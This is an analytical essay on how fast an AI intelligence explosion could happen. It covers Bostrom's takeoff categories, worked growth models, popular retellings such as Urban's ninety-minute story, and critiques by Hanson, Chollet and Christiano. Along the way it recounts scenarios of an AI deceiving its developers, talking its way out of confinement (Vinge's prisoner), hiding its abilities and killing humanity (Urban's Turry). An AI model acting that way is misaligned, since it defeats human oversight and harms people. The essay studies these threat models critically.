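Bostrom measures takeoff from when a machine reaches human level to when it reaches "strong superintelligence", at which point a single system is more capable than the whole of human civilisation. By this definition, a machine that outperformed every individual scientist would still be partway through its takeoff.

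A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for politics to adapt. Governments can try one policy after another, train experts and negotiate treaties, and they will probably discard most of their early preparations as they find better ones. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People have time to respond in part, but they have to rely mostly on existing institutions and tools, because there is too little time to build new ones or settle difficult disputes between countries.

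A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that people then have almost no opportunity to deliberate and may notice nothing unusual until it is too late, so their fate depends on preparations they have already made. If the takeoff lasts days, someone might still have time to act, but only in a way that is simple or planned in advance.

A government that expects a fast takeoff therefore has to finish its work before the takeoff starts, but it can leave most of that work for later if it expects a slow one. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, similarly wrote that an AI able to take control before anyone can react calls for a very different approach from one that develops gradually over decades. However, Bostrom based his descriptions on his judgement of how quickly people respond, not on measured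 response times.

### Effort divided by difficulty

To work out which range a takeoff would fall into, Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of optimization power needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit from its current level. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), her notes for an online reading group on the book, the researcher Katja Grace points out that the equation is true by definition. It can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies how the two quantities will change.

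Some of the effort comes from people and some from the machine. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which the machine's own work drives most of its further improvement. Suppose that people always supply 100 units of effort a year, and that the machine supplies one unit a year for each point of its intelligence. Crossover then comes at 100 points. Suppose also that gaining one more point takes 10 units of effort at crossover. The table shows how many points the machine gains per year if the effort needed per point stays constant, halves each time intelligence doubles, or doubles each time intelligence doubles.

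| Machine's intelligence | Total effort per year | Yearly gain, constant recalcitrance | Yearly gain, falling recalcitrance | Yearly gain, rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 11 | 1.1 | 110 |
| 100 (crossover) | 200 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 110 | 1,100 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 1,010 | 101,000 | 10 |

Crossover alone doesn't make a takeoff fast, because the speed also depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, the yearly gain rises from 20 points to 1,010, and nearly all of the increase comes from the machine's own effort. But the machine's growth rate falls from 20% a year at crossover to 10%, and it takes 17 years to get from 100 points to 1,000. If recalcitrance falls, the same step takes six years, and the equation then goes to infinity within another year. If recalcitrance rises, the step takes 73 years.

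Crossover may also be a long way off. In Grace's example, Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. If Google makes searching 10% faster, the staff save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Even instant searches would save them only 0.5%. To reach crossover, Google would have to improve nearly everything its employees do.

### Why he expected the ratio to rise

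Bostrom considered each way of raising intelligence separately. Better diet and public health soon bring steeply diminishing returns. Genetic selection could become easier with practice, but each generation still has to grow up. People already put vast effort into improving organisations, but global productivity grows only a couple of per cent a year. None of these routes looks able to produce a takeoff within days.

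Bostrom thought machines might be much easier to improve. One last insight could complete a program that was otherwise ready. A machine that had just learned to read well could absorb everything on the internet, and its owners could buy it many more computers.

Grace wasn't persuaded, because she expected developers to have already used the available text and hardware to get the machine to human level. Later practice supports her on the text, since developers now train language models on enormous collections of it from the beginning. One commenter replied that a human-level machine could earn or steal money for more hardware, but that this would matter only to a tiny project, not to one with government funding. Grace thought the last insight was conceivable but rare on a large scale, and saw no reason to expect it more in AI than in any other technology.

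Two more of Bostrom's arguments are about how little warning people might get. In the first, a system performs only as well as the better of its two parts, say a set of specialised techniques and a general reasoner. The reasoner could improve rapidly for years without affecting the results, until it overtook the specialised techniques and the whole system suddenly began to improve at the reasoner's pace. The second, which he took from Yudkowsky, is that people exaggerate the distance between a village idiot and Einstein. They might dismiss a series of improving machines as equally stupid, and then be astonished when one passed through the whole human range. Grace objected that both arguments show how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, without showing that it will be low. She is right, but unnoticed improvement is still a problem for anyone who plans to respond during the takeoff.

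Bostrom also expected effort to increase. A human-level machine would attract money and researchers, and after crossover its own contribution would grow with its ability. Grace checked the point about money against renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis. She found surprisingly little relationship between the funding and several measures of technical progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. This is only one case, though she picked it before seeing the data.

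### An eighteen-month example

Bostrom's worked example starts with a system whose capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant human effort. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence. He then asked what would happen if it kept falling in this way once the machine joined in. With intelligence *I* set to 1 at crossover and time measured in months, the equation is:

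dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) × I × (1 + I)

In the bracket, 1 represents people's effort and *I* represents the machine's. The first doubling after crossover takes 7.5 months instead of 18. A thousandfold gain takes just under 18 months, and the solution goes to infinity at 18 months.

This is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's categories. The overnight part comes only in the last 19 hours, when the machine goes from a thousand times its crossover level to infinity. By then, people would have had nearly a year and a half to notice that something was happening.

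The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom misread the history behind the example. Bostrom said that an 18-month doubling roughly matches Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, combined with advances in software. But the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the effort was far from constant.

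This correction makes less difference than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors grew by a factor of about three million over the same period, so the effort needed for each additional transistor still fell by a factor of more than 160,000. If recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation fell at this slightly lower rate, the solution would go to infinity after about 23 months instead of 18.

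Thorstad's stronger objection is that transistors are a poor measure of intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If each doubling of hardware adds the same fixed amount of intelligence and takes at least as much effort as the one before, recalcitrance is constant or rising. In that case, the machine's intelligence doesn't become infinite at a finite date, and Bostrom's figure of 18 months no longer follows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly finds that growth to infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than more recent models imply. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, so a failure of Bostrom's example wouldn't rule out rapid acceleration.

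### What he thought likely

Early in the chapter, Bostrom writes that a takeoff, if one occurs, will probably be "explosive". He is announcing that he will argue against a slow takeoff, so the word covers a takeoff of two years as well as one of two hours. Out of context, it sounds like a prediction of the overnight version.

By the end of the chapter, Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Reviewers differ in how strongly they state his view. Grace says such a takeoff "looks likely" to him, and Thorstad says "highly likely". Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, says only that Bostrom wants people to take the possibility quite seriously, and quotes his statement that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded". Brundage also quotes an earlier chapter, in which Bostrom says human-level machine intelligence may "perhaps fairly soon thereafter" lead to superintelligence.

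None of these versions singles out hours. In Grace's ten-step outline of the chapter's argument, the conclusion is that human-level AI would probably become superintelligent "within minutes to years". The premises concern whether effort will grow and whether recalcitrance will stay low, and they aren't precise enough to distinguish an afternoon from three years. Hours are only part of the range covered by one of the two categories Bostrom thought likely, although critiques such as *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* treat a takeoff of days or hours as his main argument.

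### Whether one project wins

Bostrom's next chapter gives another reason to care about speed. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to give its holder complete world domination. A project with such a lead could establish a "singleton", a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the global level.

Bostrom argued that in a fast takeoff, the leading project would almost certainly finish its takeoff before any rival began. In a slow one, several projects would probably be taking off at once, with none far enough ahead to dominate the others. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

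The outcome depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the projects, and on the shape of the curve. If two projects both follow Bostrom's 18-month example, with the second six months behind, the first is 1.7 times as capable when the second reaches crossover. A year later, the first has reached a thousand times the crossover level and the second about four times. If the second were one month behind instead, it would have reached only 25 times the crossover level when the first reached a thousand. If both had kept doubling every 18 months, a six-month lead would always have left the first 1.26 times as capable as the second.

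On this curve, a moderate takeoff can give one project an overwhelming lead even though everyone has 18 months to respond. The calculation assumes that the second project cannot copy, buy or steal anything from the first, and 18 months is a long time to prevent that.

### Where the boundaries fall

Bostrom's three ranges leave a gap between days and months. A three-week takeoff is too long for "minutes, hours or days" and too short for "months or years", although he counts weeks as fast when he discusses rival projects in the next chapter. Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" falls partly in this gap.

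Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, used two categories instead of Bostrom's three. They called a takeoff fast if it lasted months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasted years or decades. Bostrom would call both a six-month and a three-year takeoff moderate, whereas they would call the first fast and the second slow.

Much later work on intelligence explosions concerns durations Bostrom would have called moderate. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, considers decades of progress compressed into years or months. It warns that people would have to handle the resulting problems far faster than their institutions were designed to, without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

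## How the explosion came to be told as an overnight event

People who have never read Good, Yudkowsky or Bostrom may still know of the intelligence explosion from an essay, a blog post or a film. An early example is an essay the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, after Good's papers and before Yudkowsky's first posts.

### "Perhaps in the blink of an eye"

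*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones in less and less time. From the human point of view, all the old rules would stop applying, "perhaps in the blink of an eye".

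Vinge put "perhaps" in front of the phrase, and in his next sentence he used a much longer scale, writing that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen within the next century. He mentioned hours only in a parenthesis, noting that Greg Bear, another science-fiction writer, had pictured the major changes taking "a matter of hours".

Vinge forecast that the change would probably be faster than any technical revolution so far. This is close to Good's definition of "explosive" and, like it, sets no duration. Vinge then asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after a superhuman intelligence first exists, and answered only with an analogy to the rise of humankind. He didn't choose between the two intervals, which differ by a factor of about thirty. For the earlier step, from a machine equal to a person to one that is better, he wrote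 "shortly thereafter".

Vinge used speed of thought in a separate argument, about whether people could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Several years of the prisoner's thinking would take only a few minutes of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would offer "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Good had used the same factor of a million without drawing this conclusion. The argument is about how little time the masters have. It doesn't show that an intelligence explosion would be fast, because a machine could escape this way without becoming any more intelligent.

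Vinge also expected a long and visible approach. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, and the Singularity would be a commonplace idea before it arrived. The event that set it off might still surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were just adjusting parameters. He allowed that the Singularity might never happen if nobody could automate the design work needed to keep hardware improving. He also wanted more research on using computers to amplify human intelligence. LessWrong lists him among those who consider a soft takeoff safer and easier to engineer than a hard one.

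Vinge quoted Good's argument at length, including the condition that the machine be docile, and wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway". He didn't say that Good had given a duration. But anyone who first meets Good in this essay has just read about changes happening in the blink of an eye or, in Bear's version, in hours, and could easily assume that Good meant a similar speed.

### Ninety minutes

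The most specific popular version is *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a two-part series by the blogger Tim Urban. The first part, published on his site Wait But Why on 22 January, opens with a line from Vinge's essay, so in this case the link between the two is documented. In a note at the top, Urban wrote that the post had taken him three weeks because he could not believe what he was reading and wanted to learn as much as he could.

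Within two weeks, another blogger had quoted the passage about speed (Kottke, 2015, *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*). In the quoted passage, the first AI with low-level general intelligence arrives after decades of work and understands the world about as well as a four-year-old. Within an hour it produces a theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics. Ninety minutes after that, it is a superintelligence "170,000 times more intelligent than a human".

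The ninety minutes therefore begin with the theory of physics, and the whole rise from a four-year-old's level takes up to two and a half hours. If multiples of human intelligence mean anything, a machine that started at the adult human level would have to double its ability about every nine minutes to reach 170,000 times that level in two and a half hours. One that started at a four-year-old's level would have to double its ability even faster. Urban also gives the machine an IQ of 12,952, which is about 130 times the human average of 100, far short of 170,000 times. Both figures are best read as saying that the machine's intelligence is enormous.

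Urban introduced the story with the words "this could happen", presenting a two-hour transition to superintelligence as possible. Just before it, he made a stronger but vaguer claim, that many thinkers in the field think a human-level machine would probably become superintelligent "very quickly". The difference between the two claims is easy to miss because he tells the story in the present tense with exact times.

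The second part of the Wait But Why series is less definite about timing. Urban pictures intelligence as a staircase with chimpanzees two steps below people. A machine might take years to climb the first step above chimpanzees. Once it was two steps above people, the next step might take only hours, and at ten steps above people it might jump four steps every second. Urban gives no time for the first two steps above people, where a takeoff from human level begins.

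A rough calculation can fill the gap. Suppose the first step up from chimpanzee level takes two years, a step starting two levels above people takes five hours, and the steps in between shorten by a constant factor. The machine would then take about two weeks to go from human level to two levels above it. That would be extremely fast, but on this curve steps take only hours after the machine is as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

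In the same series, Urban guessed that the typical expert would have given even odds of superintelligence within about twenty years of human-level AI, some 70,000 times as long as two and a half hours. He based this on a 2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which the median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. From that guess, he arrived at 2060 for superintelligence.

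Tim Urban was less careful with Bostrom's book. On Wait But Why, he lists the three durations correctly and says "the jury's out" on which will prove right, but then says Bostrom believes a fast takeoff is the most likely. Bostrom considered a fast or a moderate takeoff likely, and a moderate one can last for years.

Urban illustrated the fast takeoff with Turry, an AI that a fictional company builds to produce handwritten notes. After its takeoff, Turry hides its new ability, persuades the engineers to connect it to the internet for an hour, and starts thousands of plans. It then spends a month on them, mostly building tiny self-replicating machines, before it kills everyone. In both this story and Yudkowsky's 2008 example, in which the AI waits three days for its proteins, only the rise in ability happens within hours.

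Urban's reading list recommends three books, by Bostrom, the writer James Barrat and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and includes Vinge's essay among the articles. The list has nothing by Good or Yudkowsky, although Urban quotes Yudkowsky in the text. Urban also repeats Good's phrase about the last invention people will ever make, but leaves out the condition that the machine be docile.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Yudkowsky's own Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a correction in May 2015, *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015). He generally agreed with Urban's posts and wrote that they were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's 2006 book. But he pointed out that only a minority of thinkers expected a very quick passage to superintelligence. He also objected to the ninety-minute timeline because a machine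 gets much of its knowledge by interacting with the world, so it sometimes has to wait for a slow natural process, and even a one-second experiment counts as slow in this context.

Organisations concerned with AI safety nevertheless passed Urban's series on to newcomers. Guan (2015) called it "a perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technology. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, included the first part in its podcast of course readings.

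### Films, blogs and textbooks

Urban observed in a footnote that the film *Her* makes speed the AI character's most prominent advantage over people. According to daveshap, the idea of a fast takeoff was "clearly inspired by Skynet and The Terminator", Skynet being the military computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He cites nothing to support this, and Yudkowsky's earliest version, from 1996, was a series of doublings in computer speed. The films also aren't a very good match for the overnight version, since in *Terminator 2* (1991) Skynet becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997, 25 days after it goes online.

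In another popular version, AI advances from ordinary human ability to genius very quickly without any self-improvement. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) retells Yudkowsky's argument that people exaggerate the gap in intelligence between an ordinary person and a genius. Alexander imagines an AI that reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. He writes that, for all anyone knows, it could then match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein within the same month.

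A machine improving at a steady pace could pass through the human range in a week and still be a decade from superintelligence. If the gap between the average person and Einstein is a thousandth of the gap between a chimpanzee and the average person, a machine that took ten years to cross the larger gap would cross the smaller one in under four days. At that pace, it would need another ten years to get as far above the average person as the average person is above a chimpanzee.

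"Overnight" can also describe what outsiders see. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagines engineers making gradual improvements inside a company until the result hits the public "like an earthquake overnight". In that case the surprise depends on when the company releases its work, which may have taken years.

The short durations have also become part of the definition of a fast takeoff. CeSIA's textbook chapter describes a fast takeoff as a dramatic increase in capability over "perhaps days or even hours" and a slow one as gradual improvement over months or years. Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks falls between the two. CeSIA also defines takeoff speed by how quickly AI becomes dramatically more powerful than it is today, so it measures from present systems, whether or not they have reached human level. To convey the pace, it asks readers to imagine an AI making as much progress every day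 as separated the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI released those models nearly three years apart, so this would be about a thousandfold acceleration.

Some researchers define and discuss an overnight intelligence explosion while doubting that it will happen. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for example, describes an extremely sudden switch from human-driven to AI-driven progress as unlikely, and discusses the time lags in each feedback loop.

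By contrast, some retellings treat speed as settled. About two years after Urban's first part appeared, TheOnlyRealTodd, a member of a programmers' forum, summarised it as claiming that the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence "would be super fast". A critical talk on the website Idle Words, also titled *Superintelligence* like Bostrom's book, presents the case for alarm as a chain of premises, including a "time scale premise" which implies that self-improvement could happen very quickly.

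### The versions compared

The table lists how long the explosion takes in each version and how firmly the author claimed that duration. It includes definitions because readers often see them before any argument.

| Text | Start | End | Duration | Strength of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine exists | Human intelligence "left far behind" | None given | The explosion is certain if people build the machine |
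| Vinge, 1993 | A superhuman intelligence exists | The "Post-Human era" | "A month or two (or a day or two)" | Possible; faster than earlier technical revolutions, probably |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Improvements begin to set off further improvements | Far smarter than anything else around | Weeks or hours | Likely at some point |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human level | More capable than all of human civilisation | Minutes to days (fast); months or years (moderate); decades or centuries (slow) | Fast or moderate is likely |
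| Urban, 2015, part 1 | A four-year-old's understanding | 170,000 times human intelligence | Up to 2½ hours | Possible |
| Urban, 2015, part 2 | Human level | Superintelligence | About 20 years | His guess at the median expert's view |
| Slate Star Codex, 2017 | Average person | Einstein | Less than a month | Possible |
| TheOnlyRealTodd, forum post | Human level | As far above people as people are above ants | "Super fast" | Certain once the machine exists |
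| Idle Words talk | Human level | A natural limit, perhaps far above people | "Very quickly" | A premise of the argument under attack |
| LessWrong entry | Often human level | Able to control the fate of civilisation | Minutes, days or months | Definition |
| CeSIA textbook | Today's AI | Dramatically more powerful AI | "Perhaps days or even hours" | Definition |
| daveshap | Roughly human level | Vastly superhuman | "Potentially days or even hours" | Definition; he thinks it infeasible |

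The hours in the popular version came from serious authors, who proposed an overnight takeoff as part of a wider range of timescales. Yudkowsky wrote "hours" in 2008 and allowed for seconds in 2013, and Bostrom's fast takeoff can last minutes. Urban was also right, as Muehlhauser granted, that many people in the field expected a very quick transition.

The simplest change that retellings make is to Good's claim, where they add an adverb. In You On AI's *I. J. Good*, a page in an online guide, his claim is that a loop could "quickly" leave human intelligence far behind. EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion* includes "rapidly" in its definition of his term. Neither adds a number, but both turn an argument about machines designing machines into one about time. Other restatements avoid this. Yudkowsky restated Good's thesis in the abstract of his 2013 report without any word for speed, and *The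 Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds only that the design step can repeat, which Good had left implicit.

Retellings of Yudkowsky and Bostrom keep only the short end of their range of takeoff times. Definitions that give "days or even hours" omit Yudkowsky's weeks and the months and years he allowed in 2013. Urban's summary of Bostrom leaves out the moderate takeoff. LessWrong is an exception, since its definition of a hard takeoff extends to months.

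The change of starting point is harder to notice because the number of hours stays the same. Good and Vinge both started with a machine that was already superhuman, but Urban's story starts with a four-year-old's understanding, so the same few hours have to cover the rest of human ability as well as everything beyond it. If growth keeps accelerating, only the last stretch happens within hours. Treating the last nineteen hours of Bostrom's eighteen-month example as the whole rise from human level would make the takeoff about 700 times faster than he described.

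Claims about speed also become firmer as people repeat them. In the forum post, one reader turned Urban's "could" into "would" and kept an "if" only for whether anyone could build the machine, though one anonymous post can't show how common this is. In the Idle Words talk, speed is a necessary premise of the argument for disaster, so a critic can reject the whole argument by showing that a very quick takeoff is implausible. That objection works against the two-and-a-half-hour story but not against Yudkowsky's qualified 2008 position, because he had conceded that his core argument would still hold if takeoff took two years.

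## Can self-improvement be that fast? Objections and replies

Most critics of hard takeoff have argued against a takeoff that lasts hours or days. They seldom work out whether the same reasoning rules out one that lasts six months or two years, and some of them expect changes nearly that fast. Hanson, who began disputing Yudkowsky's timescales in 1996, is one of them.

### Many inventors, many parts

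In the 2008 debate, Hanson reasoned from the history of economies. As Alexander retells it in Astral Codex Ten, mechanical gears led to the steam engine, which led to the railway, and each invention gave other people something to build on. After some decades the world had changed, but nobody could point to the moment when industrialisation happened. In such a world, a firm that makes a discovery still buys nearly everything else from other firms, which can soon buy or copy the discovery.

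The Reducing Suffering essay *AGI continues default trends* suggests why one breakthrough changes the whole economy so little. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) The essay models the world economy as the sum of 100 equally important components. If one component grew tenfold overnight, the total would rise by only 9%, and if it grew a hundredfold, the total would not quite double.

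Yudkowsky doesn't think general intelligence is one component among a hundred. He wrote that evolution selected the human brain for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brain could build a nuclear plant. A machine with that kind of generality could improve many components at once. By 2021 he thought events had supported his view. Hanson had expected AI to advance field by field, but GPT-3, a single language model, could attempt many kinds of tasks.

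He was probably right about generality. Hanson's picture is also dated because he expected the first human-level machines to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. But if several firms build general systems at about the same time, every component can improve quickly without any firm leaping ahead.

Hanson's objection is therefore mainly about locality, and it allows for a wide range of speeds. He expected the economy to double every month to a year in the next economic era, so a thousandfold increase would take between ten months and ten years.

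### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, made a more radical objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He rejected the idea of a "seed AI", a system slightly better than people at solving problems in general, whose work on its successors would immediately leave people far behind. He argued that improving a brain alone can't make it arbitrarily intelligent, because a brain works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He doubted that a human brain in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days. He also mentioned children who grow up in the wild and can't acquire language when they return to human company. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine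 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world sets only an orderly selection of those problems. His illustration is a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next flip as:

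(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next flip. Always answering 73% is the perfect rule for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and a bad rule for most others. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still. If the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles at a one-in-three chance of heads for every flip, while a person notices the pattern and predicts each one. On a truly random sequence, neither does much worse than guessing.

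The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a machine more general than a person. The other examples don't establish much either. People have walked on the Moon and learned to fly aircraft, although evolution prepared them for neither. The part of the brain that handles vision develops badly without light in childhood, but Yudkowsky attributed this to evolution relying on light because it was always there. An engineer could design a system that didn't need it.

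Chollet's point about surroundings does matter for speed, because a better learner needs fewer observations but still has to wait for each one. Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred flips to estimate a coin's bias, which takes about three minutes at one flip a second. If each observation were instead a year-long medical trial that depended on the last, the same number of observations would take about two centuries.

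Yudkowsky's best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had started by learning from many human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with none and reached a level far above humans after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky asked why general problem-solving should be any different. One reason is that a computer can simulate Go completely, so the program could generate its own experience at computer speed. Parts of AI research, such as making code run faster, can also be done entirely on a computer, but a medical trial can't.

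The three days also exclude the time people spent designing the program. A commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* quotes Christiano, who wrote that machine-learning systems often go from very poor to very good within days of training. He added that this seems almost irrelevant to takeoff speed, which depends on how much better each new system is than earlier ones.

Diminishing returns are a separate problem. Alexander cites research suggesting that science usually needs an exponentially growing number of researchers to maintain a constant rate of discovery. He imagines Elon Musk replacing his own brain with an equally capable computer and spending a year finding an improvement that raises his IQ by one point. The second point might take Musk longer, because he has already found the easiest improvement, or less time, because he is now slightly cleverer.

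A hundred points take about 20 years if each takes 5% less time than the last, and about 2,600 years if each takes 5% more. Diminishing returns can therefore prevent an explosion, but their absence doesn't produce an overnight one. Even with each step 5% shorter than the last, Musk would have to find the first improvement in 72 minutes to gain the hundred points within a day.

Alexander suggests that Yudkowsky would reject the year-long first step. If people had a machine as intelligent as Musk today, they could run it on more hardware tomorrow and, with a little ordinary progress in algorithms, have one twice as intelligent. Whether they could depends on how much spare hardware there is.

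### Research in an afternoon

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (December 2018) calls it "simply absurd" that research could take AI from clearly below human level to obviously above it within days or hours. One reader who largely agreed with the essay asked its author to avoid the word "absurd".

The author treats this as Bostrom's main view and finds Bostrom's arguments circular, because they assume the rapid progress they are supposed to establish. For example, the gap between a village idiot and Einstein may be tiny on the scale of all possible minds, but we can't infer from this how many days it takes to cross. A commenter fairly replies that the size of the gap is some evidence, since a shorter distance usually takes less time. It still isn't enough to tell whether the crossing would take a week or five years.

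The essay's most direct argument is that no project of this size has ever moved that fast. Until a machine matches people, only human-level minds can do the research, and they take years. This is a convincing argument that reaching human level will be slow. But Bostrom starts timing when the machine reaches human level, and after that both people and machines can do the research.

The hardware argument is more useful because it still applies then. In Yudkowsky's 2008 example, an AI suddenly gains 10,000 times its original computing power. According to the critique, this is implausible, as Grace also thought, because the developers of any promising system would already be using about as much hardware as they could get. Extra processors also help only with work that can run in parallel. If a twentieth of a program's steps have to run one after another, adding processors can make it at most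 twenty times as fast. Yudkowsky's example would need to run 2,600 times as fast to finish in a week.

The author also expects the machine to need many specialised subsystems, which engineers could get to work together only through long trial and error. Together with the limits on hardware, this makes a takeoff within hours very unlikely for a system that already fills its developers' computers. A takeoff over six months is more plausible, because the developers would have time to install more machines, rewrite the algorithms to run in parallel and test a great many combinations, especially if the AI did much of the work.

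One argument in the essay does support a timescale longer than months. To take over the world, a superintelligence would need factories, power supplies, raw materials and perhaps lawyers to obtain permits, and the author thinks all this would take years or even decades. A commenter disagrees, imagining self-replicating machines that double every 100 seconds and make a million nuclear missiles in about two hours, using uranium from the sea. A second commenter asks how much water that would take. That commenter's figures for uranium imply roughly half the Mediterranean, though the commenter's own estimate was higher. The need to collect materials would therefore slow even machines that could double every 100 seconds.

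But the time needed to build factories limits what a superintelligence can do, not how quickly a machine becomes superintelligent. A machine could finish its takeoff in a data centre before its first factory was built.

### Weaker systems come first

In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argues that if developers can build something impressive this year, they could probably have built a slightly worse version last year, and that version would already have been valuable. This argument doesn't depend on how long any particular experiment takes. It underlies his test, in which a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

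*A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out what this requires. Suppose AI output can substitute for human output and triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% of human output to 300%, which takes the total from 2 to 4, with human output counted as 1. Over the previous four years, AI went from about 1% of human output to 100%. With a little growth in human output, the total doubled then too, so Christiano's condition holds.

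Takeoff is "fast" in Christiano's sense if the first one-year doubling of total output begins before a four-year doubling has finished. This happens if AI output more than about triples each year. If it grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people, and no four-year doubling has come before it. Even this takeoff would not happen overnight, since AI output would need six years to go from a thousandth of human output to a thousand times as much.

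In 2021, in a written exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano applied the same reasoning to how long a takeoff would last. He argued that if some system could take off in a day, a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, so the slower takeoff would have happened first.

A simple model makes this precise. Let T be how long a takeoff would last if it began now, and suppose that T halves every h as AI improves. A takeoff that begins at time t finishes at t + T(t). Beginning earlier gives a head start, and beginning later gives a faster takeoff. The earliest finish comes from beginning when

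T = h / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 h

| T halves every | Length of the first takeoff to finish |
|---|---|
| Year | 17 months |
| 3 months | 4.3 months |
| Week | 10 days |
| 17 hours | 1 day |

Yudkowsky's 2013 argument against takeoffs lasting centuries also counts against very short ones. For the first completed takeoff to last a day, the expected length of a takeoff would already have to be halving every 17 hours while people were still in charge of the research. If it halves every year, even a six-month takeoff comes too late to be the first, because a slower one that began earlier would already have finished.

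Christiano's own estimate is similar. He expected AI to take about a year to double its impact once it contributed as much as people did. He also imagined AI research doubling in speed, doubling again six months later, and again three months after that. If the first doubling takes a year, the whole series adds up to two years, by the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's 1996 series.

Under the model's assumptions, T shrinks smoothly and somebody begins as soon as it is worthwhile. Yudkowsky rejected the first assumption. He again used the comparison of a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if neutrons multiply by 0.999 each generation and grows if they multiply by 1.001. Below such a threshold, T is infinite, so a slower takeoff cannot come first. He also pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

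Crossing a threshold may be sudden, but the growth after it can be slow. If each cycle of improvement multiplies a quantity by 1.001, the quantity takes about 693 cycles to double. That is about 29 days if a cycle takes an hour, and nearly two years if it takes a day. A takeoff within hours would need a large jump past the threshold or very short cycles.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for large jumps was the evolution of humans from ancestors much like chimpanzees. Alexander maps the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period onto the history of AI since 1955, which turns the seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans into about one year. Yudkowsky preferred a later interval, the 10,000 years in which people went from mediocre at improving their mental systems to barely able to build AI. He translated this into a month, or possibly an hour, for AI to go from mediocre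 to great at self-improvement. On Alexander's scale, the 10,000 years become about twelve hours. Alexander calls the comparison forced, and it's hard to see why the speeds of evolution and computer engineering should have any fixed ratio.

Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for a long time. Alexander compares this to a company that designs excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales will jump once someone notices, but AI companies are always looking for profitable improvements. Alexander found this reply persuasive enough to give the chimpanzee example little weight, and it seems the better explanation of the jump from chimpanzees to humans.

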